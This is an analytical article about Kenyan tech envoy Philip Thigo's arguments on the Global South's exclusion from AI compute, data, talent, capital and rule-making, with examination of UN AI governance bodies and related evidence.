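# Philip Thigo on Global South inclusion and the AI divide

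## Who Philip Thigo is and what the argument says

Philip Thigo is Kenya's Special Envoy on Technology, representing the country to other governments, the United Nations and large technology companies. Since 2023 he has argued, in interviews, speeches and articles, that Africa and the wider Global South may end up using artificial intelligence that others build, profit from and write the rules for. The Global South is a loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific; Thigo sometimes says "global majority" instead. He wants countries to share expensive infrastructure, invest in people and have a real part in governing the technology.

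Thigo came to AI policy from work on open government. According to *H.E. Mr. Philip Thigo*, a biography on the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) website, he co-founded two transparency projects, the Budget Tracking Tool and Huduma, and created Uchaguzi, an election-monitoring platform, with the organisation Ushahidi. He later became founding director for Africa at Arizona State University's Thunderbird School of Global Management.

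In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed Thigo to the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts meant to advise the UN on governing AI. The body had 38 members from 33 countries, plus one from the UN Secretariat, according to The Star's *Public Policy Expert Philip Thigo appointed to UN advisory body on AI* (2023). Kwame Opoku counts six Africans among them in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*.

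President William Ruto created the envoy's post in March 2024, the first of its kind in Africa, and gave it to Thigo. The office belongs to both the Office of the President and the State Department for Foreign Affairs. CIO Africa's *Of Kenya’s First Special Envoy On Technology* lists its work as advising the presidency, supporting the technology industry and bringing interested parties together. The Office of the Special Envoy on Technology's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) reports that Thigo discussed AI chips and quantum technology with Denmark's tech ambassador that month and lectured the senior leadership of the Kenya Defence Forces. The office also met Uber about green transport and ran a session for cabinet staff on the responsible use of AI in executive decisions. Planners cut a list of 40 possible uses of AI to 17 "missions" that they thought were ready to pursue.

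Most of what Thigo has said since March 2024 is therefore both a personal view and Kenyan diplomacy. The UN's Internet Governance Forum lists him under "Government" in *Ambassador Philip Thigo*. In The Standard's *Kenya bets on TechPlomacy to enhance inclusive digital literacy*, Musalia Mudavadi, Kenya's Prime Cabinet Secretary, said that a 2025 government policy paper puts technology diplomacy at the core of the country's international engagement. Thigo also claims a role beyond Kenya, saying in TelecomTV's *Kenya’s tech envoy outlines AI strategy for developing nations* in March 2026 that as Africa's only tech envoy he could not speak about Kenya alone.

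Thigo's two roles can conflict within an hour, as they did at a February 2026 roundtable transcribed in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). He first warned that Africa is not homogeneous and said he would give a Kenyan answer. Later he told African countries to stop competing over who builds the best data centres, and apologised for briefly not speaking as an ambassador. Meanwhile, his own office was working to make Kenya a leading destination for technology investment.

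The pooling Thigo argues for may well be sensible for the region, but it would also bring Kenya customers. In early 2025 he told Ula Rutkowska, a researcher at Apolitical, which publishes a yearly list of officials working on AI, that Kenya had clean energy and broadband but too little computing work to fill large facilities. He then asked how neighbouring countries might use Kenya's capacity. Thigo is Kenya's envoy, but he does not speak for the whole Kenyan state. When an interviewer asked him in 2026 about a draft AI bill then in circulation, he said he did not know where it had come from.

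### Compute, the stack and three different gaps

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models, together with the chips, data centres and electricity that supply it. It is one layer of what Thigo calls the AI stack, the set of things a country needs access to before AI can be useful there. He uses the term to draw attention away from chatbots, which he considers a small part of the subject. In *How To Become A Builder Not Just A User*, a 2026 podcast episode from Tech Talk Africa, he complained that investors look only at the companies that make the most capable models, which are one of the stack's five layers.

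The number of layers varies. The longest list is in *Leveraging AI for Africa’s digital transformation and economic growth*, Thigo's (2026) article for the Ugandan newspaper *New Vision*.

| Date | Source | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Rutkowska | computing, data, talent, algorithms |
| January 2026 | Office of the Special Envoy on Technology | data, compute, talent, use cases |
| 2026 | Tech Talk Africa | compute, data, talent, use cases, model innovation |
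| May 2026 | Thigo | data, compute, energy, talent, models, use cases, governance |

Some of this is loose phrasing; in January 2026 the office also gave a version that included governance. But the additions affect the argument. If energy is a layer, Kenya already has something others want, because it generates more than 90% of its electricity from renewable sources. Including governance also makes the complaint about who writes the rules part of the complaint about who holds the stack.

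The phrase "AI divide" also needs taking apart, because it covers three gaps between countries that need not move together.

There is a gap in AI use. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a story about AI and jobs, cites a ranking by the internet statistics publisher DataReportal that put Kenya first among the countries covered, with 97.5% of respondents reporting recent use. Those respondents cannot represent the whole population, because by Thigo's own figure about 46% of Kenyans are connected to the internet.

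The AI divide includes a gap in who builds the technology. At the February roundtable, Thigo gave the example of Kenyans who ask ChatGPT for emotional advice, though its makers knew little about the context these users live in.

The last gap is in who shapes the rules. Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to coordinate research on testing AI, and Opoku notes that Kenya was the only African founding member.

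These examples suggest that Kenya does well at using AI, among people who are online, and is unusual among African countries in taking part in the meetings where officials discuss rules. It is much further behind in building AI. Most African countries are also absent from those meetings. The size of one gap is therefore a poor guide to the others, and a government could close the gap in use entirely while still buying AI built elsewhere.

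### The argument, premise by premise

Thigo's reasoning is scattered over many interviews and articles. In order, it runs like this:

1. The gains from AI go to those who hold the layers of the stack.
2. A few countries and firms hold most of those layers.
3. The same few write most of the rules.
4. Without deliberate investment and participation, the gap will widen.
5. So the countries of the Global South must build capacity, and those who make the rules must let them take part.

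The first premise depends heavily on what "hold" means. In the May 2026 article, Thigo says that if any one layer is missing, a country's control over its own technology is only talk. In the podcast he is much less strict. He says a country need not own compute so long as it can use it, and that talent, which every African country has, is the quickest route to control. The two statements are consistent if holding a layer means having dependable access to it. The premise is then hard to dispute, since nobody can profit from AI without data, computing and people who know how to use them.

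The stronger reading, that the owners of chips and models take most of the gains, is much less well supported, and Thigo himself gives a reason to doubt it. He told Tech Talk Africa that the real money is in use cases such as dairy farming, where he said applying AI raises output and therefore income. If he is right, a country of skilled users could do rather well with other people's models. He would presumably answer that such a country stays exposed to its suppliers' prices and decisions. That exposure would make the country less secure, but it could still gain.

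Thigo points mainly to the United States and China, and to the size of the firms, as evidence of the concentration in premise 2. He told Rutkowska that a country with a GDP under $100 billion cannot enter an equal partnership with a company worth $3 trillion. A country's annual output and a firm's market value are different quantities, but the comparison illustrates a real bargaining problem.

In premise 3, "rules" includes treaties, technical standards, terms of digital trade and the community rules of social media platforms, which Thigo thinks sometimes carry more force than national law. He also ties rules to money. In the May article he calls standards "the architecture of who wins", which makes rule-making one way the leaders keep their lead. If he is right, a country that builds capacity but ignores standards may find the market already set up to its disadvantage.

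The argument depends most on premise 4, because the first three premises describe the present and could all be true even if the gap were closing on its own. Something like this happened with telephones, when many African countries adopted mobile phones without first laying landlines everywhere. Thigo doesn't expect the same with AI. He told Rutkowska that leapfrogging may not be possible this time because AI requires heavy investment in compute, talent and datasets, including datasets in many languages. He is also concerned about delay, because he considers "missed use", the harm of not using a beneficial technology, worse than the misuse of AI that people worry about. He thinks hardly anyone takes the harm of missed use into account.

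But as Thigo himself mentions, the Chinese developers of Qwen and DeepSeek showed that capable models could be made for far less money than investors had assumed. He is also enthusiastic about small language models, which run on modest hardware, and has said that a small country can achieve exponential results if it invests in knowledge. Each of these points makes the entry price look lower than it did in early 2025. A narrower version of the premise still holds. People have to adapt cheap models to Kiswahili or to the drainage of a particular Nairobi street, and a country without trained people will get little from them. This is quite strong support for deliberate investment in talent, but weaker support for large spending on data centres.

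Line 5, the conclusion, combines two demands that rest on different grounds. The call to build capacity follows from the claims about who gains, who holds the layers and whether the gap will widen. The call to open up rule-making rests on premise 3 and on a value judgement that Thigo rarely states outright, that people who live under rules ought to have a say in them. A finance minister might accept the whole argument for capacity and still think that a seat on a UN panel is worth very little.

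### What has changed since 2023

When Thigo was appointed to the UN body in October 2023, before he became envoy, he spoke mostly about development and risk. He said AI posed risks to human existence but could also help with food security, climate change, disease and poverty. He also promised to make the work on safe AI include the realities and aspirations of Kenya and Africa.

By early 2025, Thigo had turned that promise into a criticism. When Rutkowska asked him what was missing from international talks on AI safety, the effort to stop AI systems causing harm, he answered, "Inclusivity." He said officials discussed safety as a matter of geopolitics and avoided inclusion because raising it brought the geopolitics into the open. His tone was sharper than in 2023, but he had already claimed that Africa belongs in the discussion when he was appointed.

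In 2026 Thigo often used the word "builders". Orwongo (2026), in *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*, quoted him in January on Kenya's move from user to creator of technology. On the podcast he said he wanted Kenyans to be builders and not users, and in May he asked whether Africans would take part as "builders, rule-makers and co-creators" or remain consumers. He had already made most of this argument in the early 2025 interview, when he said that Africa needed to build its own models, cheaper and closer to its cultures. By 2026 his priorities had changed, and he put building first and treated access as insufficient, writing in May that "access alone is not power".

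Thigo kept the word "existential" but changed what he meant by it. In 2023 he used it in its usual sense, a danger to the survival of humanity. At the February 2026 roundtable he said there was no chance of such an event, or at least of an AI setting off a nuclear weapon in Africa. He called the study of rogue models important work for a few scientists, and said that the existential risks for Africa were threats to democracy and social harmony, and systems built without African knowledge and cultures. In the May article the stakes are "existential" again, and the danger is that AI deepens inequality, makes African languages invisible and concentrates value elsewhere. These harms are serious, but they differ from the one he described in 2023, and reading the 2023 and 2026 statements as one continuous warning would misrepresent both. The regional redefinition also doesn't resolve the older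 worry, because a system that escaped its developers' control would be unlikely to spare countries that had no part in making it. Thigo still discusses AI safety. In September 2026, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026), he said that discussions on AI safety had gained momentum since a session between Ruto and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, at the summit in Nairobi.

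Thigo's argument has most recently shifted on the cause of exclusion. On 17 August 2026 he named loss of human agency, the safety of children, and exclusion as three concerns for Kenya. In a second story from that day, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), he said AI may shut a majority out of opportunity "not because of choice, but because of speed". He did not say whose choice he meant. He may have meant that people who fall behind never chose to, or that nobody chose to leave them behind.

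If he meant that nobody chose it, this is a departure from his earlier position. In early 2025 he had called the neglect of inclusion political and had pointed to laws that restrict some countries' access to technology. Governments made those choices and could reverse them. They cannot repeal the pace of change, but they can help people keep up or try to slow it down, and Thigo did not propose slowing it down. In August he was also talking about people and communities within Kenya, whereas his earlier complaint was about countries.

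His proposed remedy, however, changed little. He argued that expensive computing could make some uses of AI commercially impractical for smallholder farmers, and that Kenya should therefore build infrastructure that sectors share, since not every sector needs its own data centre. In early 2025 he had likewise said that not every country needs its own data centre.

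## Unequal access to compute, data, talent and capital

Thigo puts electricity and internet connections ahead of anything specific to AI. In early 2025 he told Rutkowska that more than 600 million Africans lacked electricity, and that 24% of people in Eastern Africa and 42% of Kenyans were online.

The electricity figure is about right, if slightly high. The World Bank (2026) reported in June 2026 that over 560 million people in sub-Saharan Africa had no power. The International Energy Agency counts roughly 600 million, according to Energize's *Electricity access stagnates as Sub-Saharan Africa remains most affected*. The lack of progress is more worrying than the gap between these counts. Africa Sustainability Matters' *Sub-Saharan Africa now accounts for 86% of Global electricity access deficit* (2026) gives 565 million for 2010 and 563 million for 2024, so fourteen years of new connections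 did little more than keep up with population growth.

Estimates of internet use in Kenya are much further apart. The World Bank's *Internet users for Kenya* puts the share of the population online at 35% in 2024, while DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025) puts it at 48% at the start of 2025. Thigo's 42%, and the 46% he gave a year later, fall between them. His 24% for Eastern Africa is plausible given the 36% for Africa in *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The ITU's figure for Africa leaves out most of North Africa, which it counts with the Arab States.

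Network coverage is also not enough. Research ICT Africa's *AfterAccess 2022 Kenya Country Report* (2025) found that nearly half the Kenyans surveyed had no device to get online with, and that the cost of data kept half of the very small businesses offline. Folli Herbert Amouzougan, a Togolese IT specialist interviewed in Sovon's *Why do less than 12 percent of Africans have AI access?* (2026), added that AI needs a stable connection, a decent phone and a language the model understands. The 12% is Amouzougan's guess at the share of Africans who have all of these, and nobody has measured the actual share.

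Thigo wants governments and lenders to pay for digital infrastructure as they pay for railways and roads.

### Compute

Africa has 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data centre capacity, according to *MWC25 Kigali* (2025), from the mobile operators' association GSMA. Much of the public hardware is old. Senegal's national supercomputer, for example, has 48 AI chips of a 2017 design, according to *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2025). *Take the Train* also describes a plan by Cassava Technologies to put up to 12,000 chips in several countries for about $720 million.

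Thigo thinks owning chips makes no economic sense for most African countries. He told Tech Talk Africa that only five or six had the energy for it, then named seven, including Senegal with some hesitation. His main concern for the rest is that the chips would sit idle. A chip loses value at much the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so its owner needs a steady supply of paying work. Kenya has clean power but too little of that work. Cheap electricity doesn't solve the problem, because the chips cost far more than the power they use.

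An illustrative calculation helps show why countries might share chips. Manouan and colleagues cite a documented African demand of 7 million chip-hours for training AI models. If that were one year's demand, about 800 chips running day and night would meet it. The calculation assumes that seven countries need 1 million hours each and that each chip costs $10,000 a year, including its share of the servers, building and power. Staff, security and network links add $2 million a year at a small site and $4 million at a large one. A country on its own has to buy enough chips for its busiest weeks, say 400, and most of them stand idle for much of the year. If the countries are busy at different times, all seven can share 1,000 chips.

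| Arrangement (invented costs) | Chips | Yearly cost | Hours used | Cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country alone | 400 | $6 million | 1 million | $6.00 |
| Seven share, busy at different times | 1,000 | $14 million | 7 million | $2.00 |
| Seven share, all busy at once | 2,800 | $32 million | 7 million | $4.57 |
| Large cluster, host country's work only | 1,000 | $14 million | 1 million | $14.00 |

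Most of the saving comes from keeping the chips in use, and less from sharing staff. The $14 case is roughly what Kenya would face if it built for the whole region but other countries did not use the chips.

Whether countries would use computing facilities in a neighbouring state depends partly on law. Thigo wants common rules that let data cross borders safely, and says Kenyan law requires only that a copy stay in the country. Manouan and colleagues found that several other African states are stricter, and that the African Union's data protection convention took almost ten years to come into force. Distance is a smaller obstacle, because the delay it adds affects voice assistants but not training jobs that run for days. Manouan and colleagues cite measured delays of 74 to 84 milliseconds when Africans reach the big American cloud services, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America.

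### Data

According to GSMA, fewer than 0.1% of online resources are in African languages, compared with 53% in English. Developers train language models largely on internet text, so the models handle most African languages much less well than English. Thigo told TelecomTV in March 2026 that the gap goes beyond text, because much of Kenya's health and creative material is not digital and a good deal of it is oral or visual.

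Thigo proposes that local developers train small language models on local material. This takes less computing power, but somebody still has to collect the missing recordings and documents, and developers still need chips. GalsenAI, a Senegalese group, relied on computing power from a start-up to build a model that reads Wolof aloud, according to Manouan and colleagues.

Thigo also proposes putting a value on data that companies already hold. On the podcast, he gave the example of mobile phone masts, which record the weather so that they can boost their signal in a storm. A network operator could share those readings for flood warnings at almost no extra cost. Under his proposal, the owner would work out what the data cost to produce, what it earns and what good it could do for the public, and then either sell it or give it away. He said that Rescue, a Kenyan ambulance company, had used Uber's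 traffic data to cut its response time from 169 minutes to 15. Better dispatching or more ambulances might explain part of so large a drop. But the general point is good, because companies that fear giving away something expensive may share more once they can put a price on it.

### Talent

Thigo calls talent "the hill we need to die on", because without it a country cannot use the other layers. Manouan and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of African students in higher education study science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They also cite an index of readiness for AI work on which East Africa scores 32.7 out of 100, compared with 38.2 for North Africa and 19.4 for Central Africa.

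Trained people often lack computing power. *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024) analysed the computing used by 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, a network that Lee founded. About 1% had AI chips in their own offices. Another 4% could pay to rent them, mostly on budgets of about $1,000 a month, and the remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or a free Google service with strict limits. Tsado and Lee estimate that a developer in a rich country can adjust a model every 30 minutes during training, while an African developer may wait up to six days.

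They recommend installing chips locally. They estimate that $1 million of cloud credits gives ten start-ups five hours a day on a chip for two years, while the same money spent on local chips gives fifteen start-ups ten hours a day for at least five years, or at least seven and a half times as many hours in total. The real advantage is probably smaller, because their comparison assumes a cloud price of about $33 an hour, twice what other figures in the same article imply. They were also arguing for a $15 million investment in local clusters.

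Thigo proposes training at every level, from primary school to the cabinet. In August 2026 he added that skills must lead to products people will pay for, as allAfrica reported. He says much less about emigration, which Manouan and colleagues consider a serious loss of talent. On the podcast he said a partnership with the United States could draw on Kenyans at American technology companies. That may well be true, but engineers have a reason to leave a country that trains them without providing the compute to run their models. This weakens his suggestion that a country can start with talent and address compute later.

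### Capital

Patient capital is money from investors willing to wait years for a profit. Thigo told Rutkowska that the big technology companies ran at a loss for years because investors expected them to pay off eventually, but that African ventures do not get "the same courtesy". He joked that those companies would not exist if they had started in Africa. He blamed rules that lenders designed for roads and bridges, and said development banks came late to AI because of their attitude to risk.

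The banks have a better case than he allows. A bridge lasts for decades and a lender can estimate its traffic, whereas a chip is out of date within a few years and its customers may not exist yet. A lender would be right to refuse a loan in the $14 case above. More patient lending would not solve the problem, but it might help if several governments promised in advance to buy chip-hours.

On the podcast, Thigo welcomed the African Development Bank's planned $10 billion AI fund but called the sum "nothing" beside what OpenAI and other developers were raising. It is small if Africa means to compete with those companies, which he elsewhere advises against, but large for what he recommends. It is almost fourteen times the cost of Cassava's plan and more than sixty times the $150 million investment that, according to Manouan and colleagues, a coalition led by the UN Development Programme has proposed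 to meet the demand for 7 million chip-hours. The real need is larger than this measured demand, which leaves out people who never ask because they cannot pay. In 2024, the UN advisory body on which Thigo sat also recommended a global fund for AI to help countries that lack compute, data and skills.

Thigo worries about the source of capital as well as the amount. In August 2026 he called Kenya's reliance on foreign investment a risk. His office, the Office of the Special Envoy on Technology, says it discussed raising domestic capital for technology with the trade minister that January.

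### The dairy farmers

Thigo's main example of what AI can do with modest resources is a dairy project that he described to Rutkowska. Software uses information on feed, weather and each cow's health to work out how a farmer could get more milk, and sends the results as PDFs over WhatsApp. Farmers can also check that the milk they handed over at the farm gate reached the cooperative and matches the recorded amount. The organisers found that farmers' largest expenses were health and education, so they added a scheme called "Maziwa ni school fees" (*maziwa* is Swahili for milk), which uses income from the extra milk to pay school fees. Thigo said the project had doubled farmers' income in six months.

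Thigo did not say how many farmers were involved, what they earned at the start, or how they compared with farmers outside the project. Space AI, a Nairobi company, probably built the service, though Thigo did not name it. In February 2026 the Kenya National Chamber of Commerce and Industry (KNCCI, 2026) launched a project with a school-fees scheme of the same name and Space AI as its technology partner. It expected more than 1,500 farmers in the first phase and announced no income results. Software is only part of the plan. A chamber official told Channel Africa that raising incomes meant dealing with losses in supply, transport and processing.

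Doubling is possible. A farmer who sells milk for $100 and spends $60 to produce it keeps $40. If sales rise to $140 and costs stay the same, the farmer keeps $80, so a 40% rise in sales doubles income, although in practice producing more milk usually requires more feed. It is harder to tell what caused the rise. CIO Africa's *Space AI, Tuiyo Cooperative Partner To Digitize Dairy Value Chain* reported that Space AI also works with the Tuiyo dairy cooperative. Paul Siret, who chairs Tuiyo, told the International Livestock Research Institute (ILRI) that milk collection there had risen from 1,500 to 3,200 litres a day, and credited a project that sent advisers to farmers. Rain can also change milk yields a great deal within six months.

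Controlled trials of similar services give reason for caution. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard written guide. The researchers could not detect an average effect on revenue or profit. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners who were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while strong performers may have gained over 15%. Weak and strong performers asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it.

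There is less evidence on farming. Agri Focus Africa's *Harnessing the benefits of digital agriculture for smallholder farmers in East Africa* reports that six text-message programmes, which reached over 128,000 farmers in Kenya and Rwanda, had modest effects at very low cost. A modern chatbot may do better. A trial in 600 Kenyan villages, registered by Abate (2025) in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, will measure yields and household income and runs until March 2027. For now, the doubling is only Thigo's claim, and the better evidence suggests smaller and less even gains.

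The project also led Thigo to ask the leading AI companies for differentiated pricing, which means charging less in poorer markets for the same product. He told Rutkowska that models and compute cost too much for small businesses to expand such services. Drug companies price some medicines this way, but it is harder with AI because each answer uses computing that the seller has to pay for, and because customers in rich countries might buy through the cheaper market. A discount also would not help people who have no way to pay. Manouan and colleagues note that cloud companies mostly charge in dollars and ask for bank cards, while only 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021. Accepting mobile money would be simpler than discounting, and possibly more useful.

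### Cheap models and the survey of AI use

Cheap models are now a serious objection to Thigo's complaint about prices, which dates from early 2025. Many are also open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model and anyone may download and adapt it. A Kenyan company can use one to build a farming service without training a model from scratch or paying for each question. Building AI locally on a large scale may therefore be unnecessary.

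The objection is strong against spending on large models of Africa's own, but weaker against the rest of Thigo's case, because somebody still has to run the downloaded model. Manouan and colleagues point out that some of the techniques that make recent models cheap work slowly or not at all on the older chips that many African institutions have. Amouzougan worries that poorer users will get weaker AI while well-connected people get the full version, and that governments will then feel less pressure to fix the electricity supply. Cheap models therefore shift the need towards a modest number of modern chips, local-language data and people who can adapt what others publish.

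The survey that ranks Kenya first for AI use also complicates an argument about exclusion. Kemp (2026) reports monthly AI use of 97.5% in Kenya, compared with 81.2% across all 54 economies surveyed and 71.5% in the United States. More than 240,000 people aged 16 and over took part in late 2025.

The research company behind the survey, GWI, interviews only internet users. It warns that where few people are online, those who are tend to be richer, younger, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. GWI also surveys people over 64, who use AI less, in only a few places, including the United States but not Kenya. Its definition of AI use is broad and includes AI features in ordinary software such as Microsoft Office.

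If 97.5% of online Kenyans use AI, and between 35% and 48% of Kenyans are online, then roughly 34% to 47% of the population uses it. This estimate is crude because the survey left out children. Thigo warned in August that the ranking does not mean Kenya has the most AI users, but he reportedly described the figure as relative to population, when it is relative to people online. The survey is still good evidence that Kenyans who get online can use AI, but it does not measure whether they can build it.

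### Can a small country leap ahead?

Thigo expressed doubt about leapfrogging in 2025, then claimed in 2026 that a small country could be "exponential". These positions are compatible if they concern different things. Mobile masts replaced copper telephone lines, so a country could skip the lines. AI replaces neither the electricity grid nor the internet, so every country still needs both. But a country can now skip the cost of training a large model, because others give their models away.

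"Exponential" is a stronger claim because it means gains that build on themselves, and Thigo offers no measurements to support it. The experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs suggests instead that AI helps those who are already doing well. It covered small businesses and used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so it is weak evidence about whole countries. Even so, the evidence better supports Thigo's 2025 doubt. A small country with a few hundred skilled people and rented chips could advance quickly in flood warnings or crop advice, but the benefits would reach only people with electricity and an internet connection.

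## Who takes part in writing the rules for AI

Countries can take part in making AI rules to different degrees. A country may have a seat in the forum where officials discuss the rules, it may influence the resulting text, or it may have the power to bind the countries and companies that build AI. Thigo tends to ask for all three together, under the name of inclusion. But a government can hold a seat for years without influencing the text, and even a text it has heavily influenced may not be binding on any company.

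When Thigo joined the UN advisory body in 2023, most countries did not have a seat on it. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. It found that seven of the UN's 193 member states had joined all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. The 118 is the more meaningful figure, because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so no other country could have joined all seven. Kenya was not among the 118, because it had signed the British declaration.

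All 118 countries now have a seat in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN forum open to every member state, so none is left out if presence is the only test. The advisory body's test was harder to meet because it did not count UN forums. The smaller initiatives still choose their own members.

### The 2025 negotiation

The advisory body had proposed a scientific panel as well as the Dialogue, and in 2025 UN member states spent six months in New York negotiating the terms of both. Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain ran the talks. Kenya spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a negotiating coalition of 134 developing countries. Its lead negotiator was Tony Oweke of Kenya's UN mission (Mwaniki, 2025, *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance*). Ekitela Lokaale, Kenya's ambassador to the UN, said ambassadors often had to step in to break deadlocks. In August 2025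 all 193 member states agreed to create the Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

Kenya spoke for 134 countries, and there is some evidence that it also influenced the outcome. In a June 2026 briefing to the General Assembly, Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the panel, credited Oweke with naming the panel's central question, which is whether science can stay independent of politics and of the AI industry. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), she said independence had been contentious in the talks because developing countries know what it means to depend on systems they cannot inspect. Panel members now declare their conflicts of interest throughout their term and restrict who can see their documents. Kenyan press accounts praise the negotiators but do not name a clause that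 they won or lost.

Thigo contributed mostly earlier, as a member of the body that proposed the two institutions. He credited Oweke with steering the talks to consensus. Korir Sing'oei, a senior official in Kenya's foreign ministry, gave Thigo more credit, saying that Thigo and the information ministry had steered much of Kenya's work, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya takes centre stage in shaping Africa’s AI future*.

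Oweke has since become a research fellow at an American think tank, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tony Oweke*. Kenya's influence in 2025 seems to have depended a good deal on one person who knew the subject. The talent problem affects diplomacy too, because a small foreign service can quickly lose such a person.

### What the two UN bodies can do

The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, publish a yearly assessment and may add short briefs on particular themes. Their mandate excludes military uses. The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society to build cooperation and explore shared principles, but neither it nor the panel can make law.

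Many developing countries seem to want more from the panel than its mandate allows. At the June briefing Uruguay, which by then spoke for the Group of 77 and China, asked what concrete recommendations the panel was considering on access to technology and infrastructure. China asked for practical and actionable recommendations, and Kenya's delegate looked forward to the panel's recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with Ressa, replied that the panel makes no recommendations, because recommending policies would quickly politicise it. Developing countries were divided on this, as India had just argued that the panel should not recommend policies.

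Sceptics of Thigo's strategy rightly say that UN bodies cannot bind the leading AI developers. The European Union's delegate reminded the June meeting that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards, or prescribe policy". The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, also opposes the whole arrangement. In February 2026 it insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly, which had been unanimous less than six months earlier, in August 2025, appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian expert. The remaining 72 member states do not appear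 in the tally.

The panel can still be useful. Its designers modelled it partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which cannot bind anyone either, but whose assessments governments used when negotiating climate treaties elsewhere. Governments could use the AI panel's assessments in the same way if they decided to negotiate an AI treaty. American opposition makes a treaty less likely, and one without the United States would leave out most of the companies that Thigo worries about. For now, the governments that can bind developers are mainly those of the countries where the developers are based and those whose markets the developers need.

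### Who sits on the panel, and what it has produced

Africa did fairly well in the appointments. The table groups the 40 members by region, based on the countries listed in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Russia is under Europe, and Israel and Türkiye are under Asia.

| Region | Members | Share of panel | Approximate share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
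| Africa | 8 | 20% | 18% |
| Asia | 12 | 30% | 59% |
| Europe | 12 | 30% | 9% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 8% |
| North America | 3 | 8% | 5% |
| Oceania | 1 | 3% | 1% |

The eight African members come from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. None is from Kenya, although Kenya helped create the panel. Relative to population, Asia is the most underrepresented region and Europe the most overrepresented.

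Nationality may be a poor guide to whose knowledge the panel draws on. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* found that most members had studied in North America or Europe and spent their careers mainly in the Global North. Its writer had seen something similar at the International Atomic Energy Agency, where officials from poorer countries held senior posts while their countries had few scientific institutions in the field. The lack of institutions at home is more serious than members' training abroad, which does not stop them from understanding the Global South. Uganda's delegate raised this lack in June, saying that developing countries do not have the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. Governments without that infrastructure have to trust the findings of the panel or of companies.

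The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July. Its members worked in seven groups, on subjects from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. No member could veto the text, and anyone who disagreed could have had a dissent printed at the end, but nobody did. Ressa told the Assembly that agreement among 40 people makes a text more moderate, and that governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

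The report supports Thigo's premise that the gap will widen without deliberate effort. The panel warned that countries will not share AI's benefits fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, people, governance and cooperation, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told UN News (2026) that the benefits go where institutions, skills and data already exist. Morocco had asked the panel to name the gap and say how to close it. The report does both in general terms, but Bengio's rule against recommendations leaves each government to decide what to fund.

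Governments discussed the findings at the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. According to the ITU, Guterres said the main lessons were the speed of AI development, the concentration of power and the persuasiveness of AI-made falsehoods. He had warned at the report's launch that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have (United Nations, 2026). Thigo made much the same point a month later, when he named speed as the cause of exclusion. African organisations could also submit written input. The Global Center on AI Governance warned in its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* that current politics and economics may steer AI towards benefiting a few powerful states and other actors. The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

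A small group of capable states could have moved faster than the UN. The advisory body proposed the panel in September 2024, UN members agreed to it the following August, and the first full annual report is due in 2027. But diplomacy and appointments caused most of the delay. Once in place, the panel wrote its preliminary report in less than five months. Bengio also pointed out that studies of AI's effects take months or years, while companies release new systems without waiting for them. A small group that relied on published research would fall behind too. Speed matters most when experts are testing a new model for dangerous abilities, and a small group with good access to developers is probably better at that. It is much less suited to deciding whose languages and development needs should count.

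The growing number of forums also puts poorer countries at a disadvantage. Tech Policy Press' *Another Commission for Global AI Governance* describes a crowded field that now includes the forty-member AI for Good Global Commission. A large foreign ministry can send somebody to each meeting, while a small one has to choose and may attend several without having influence in any of them.

### Safety talks and missed use

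Kenya already belongs to one of the small, fast groups, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network had ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. None were from Latin America or South Asia, so Thigo was right, at least about membership, to call inclusivity the gap in safety discussions. He told Rutkowska that his team members use the network to explain what safety, security and inclusivity mean in Kenya, and that they start with inclusivity and trust before turning to safety.

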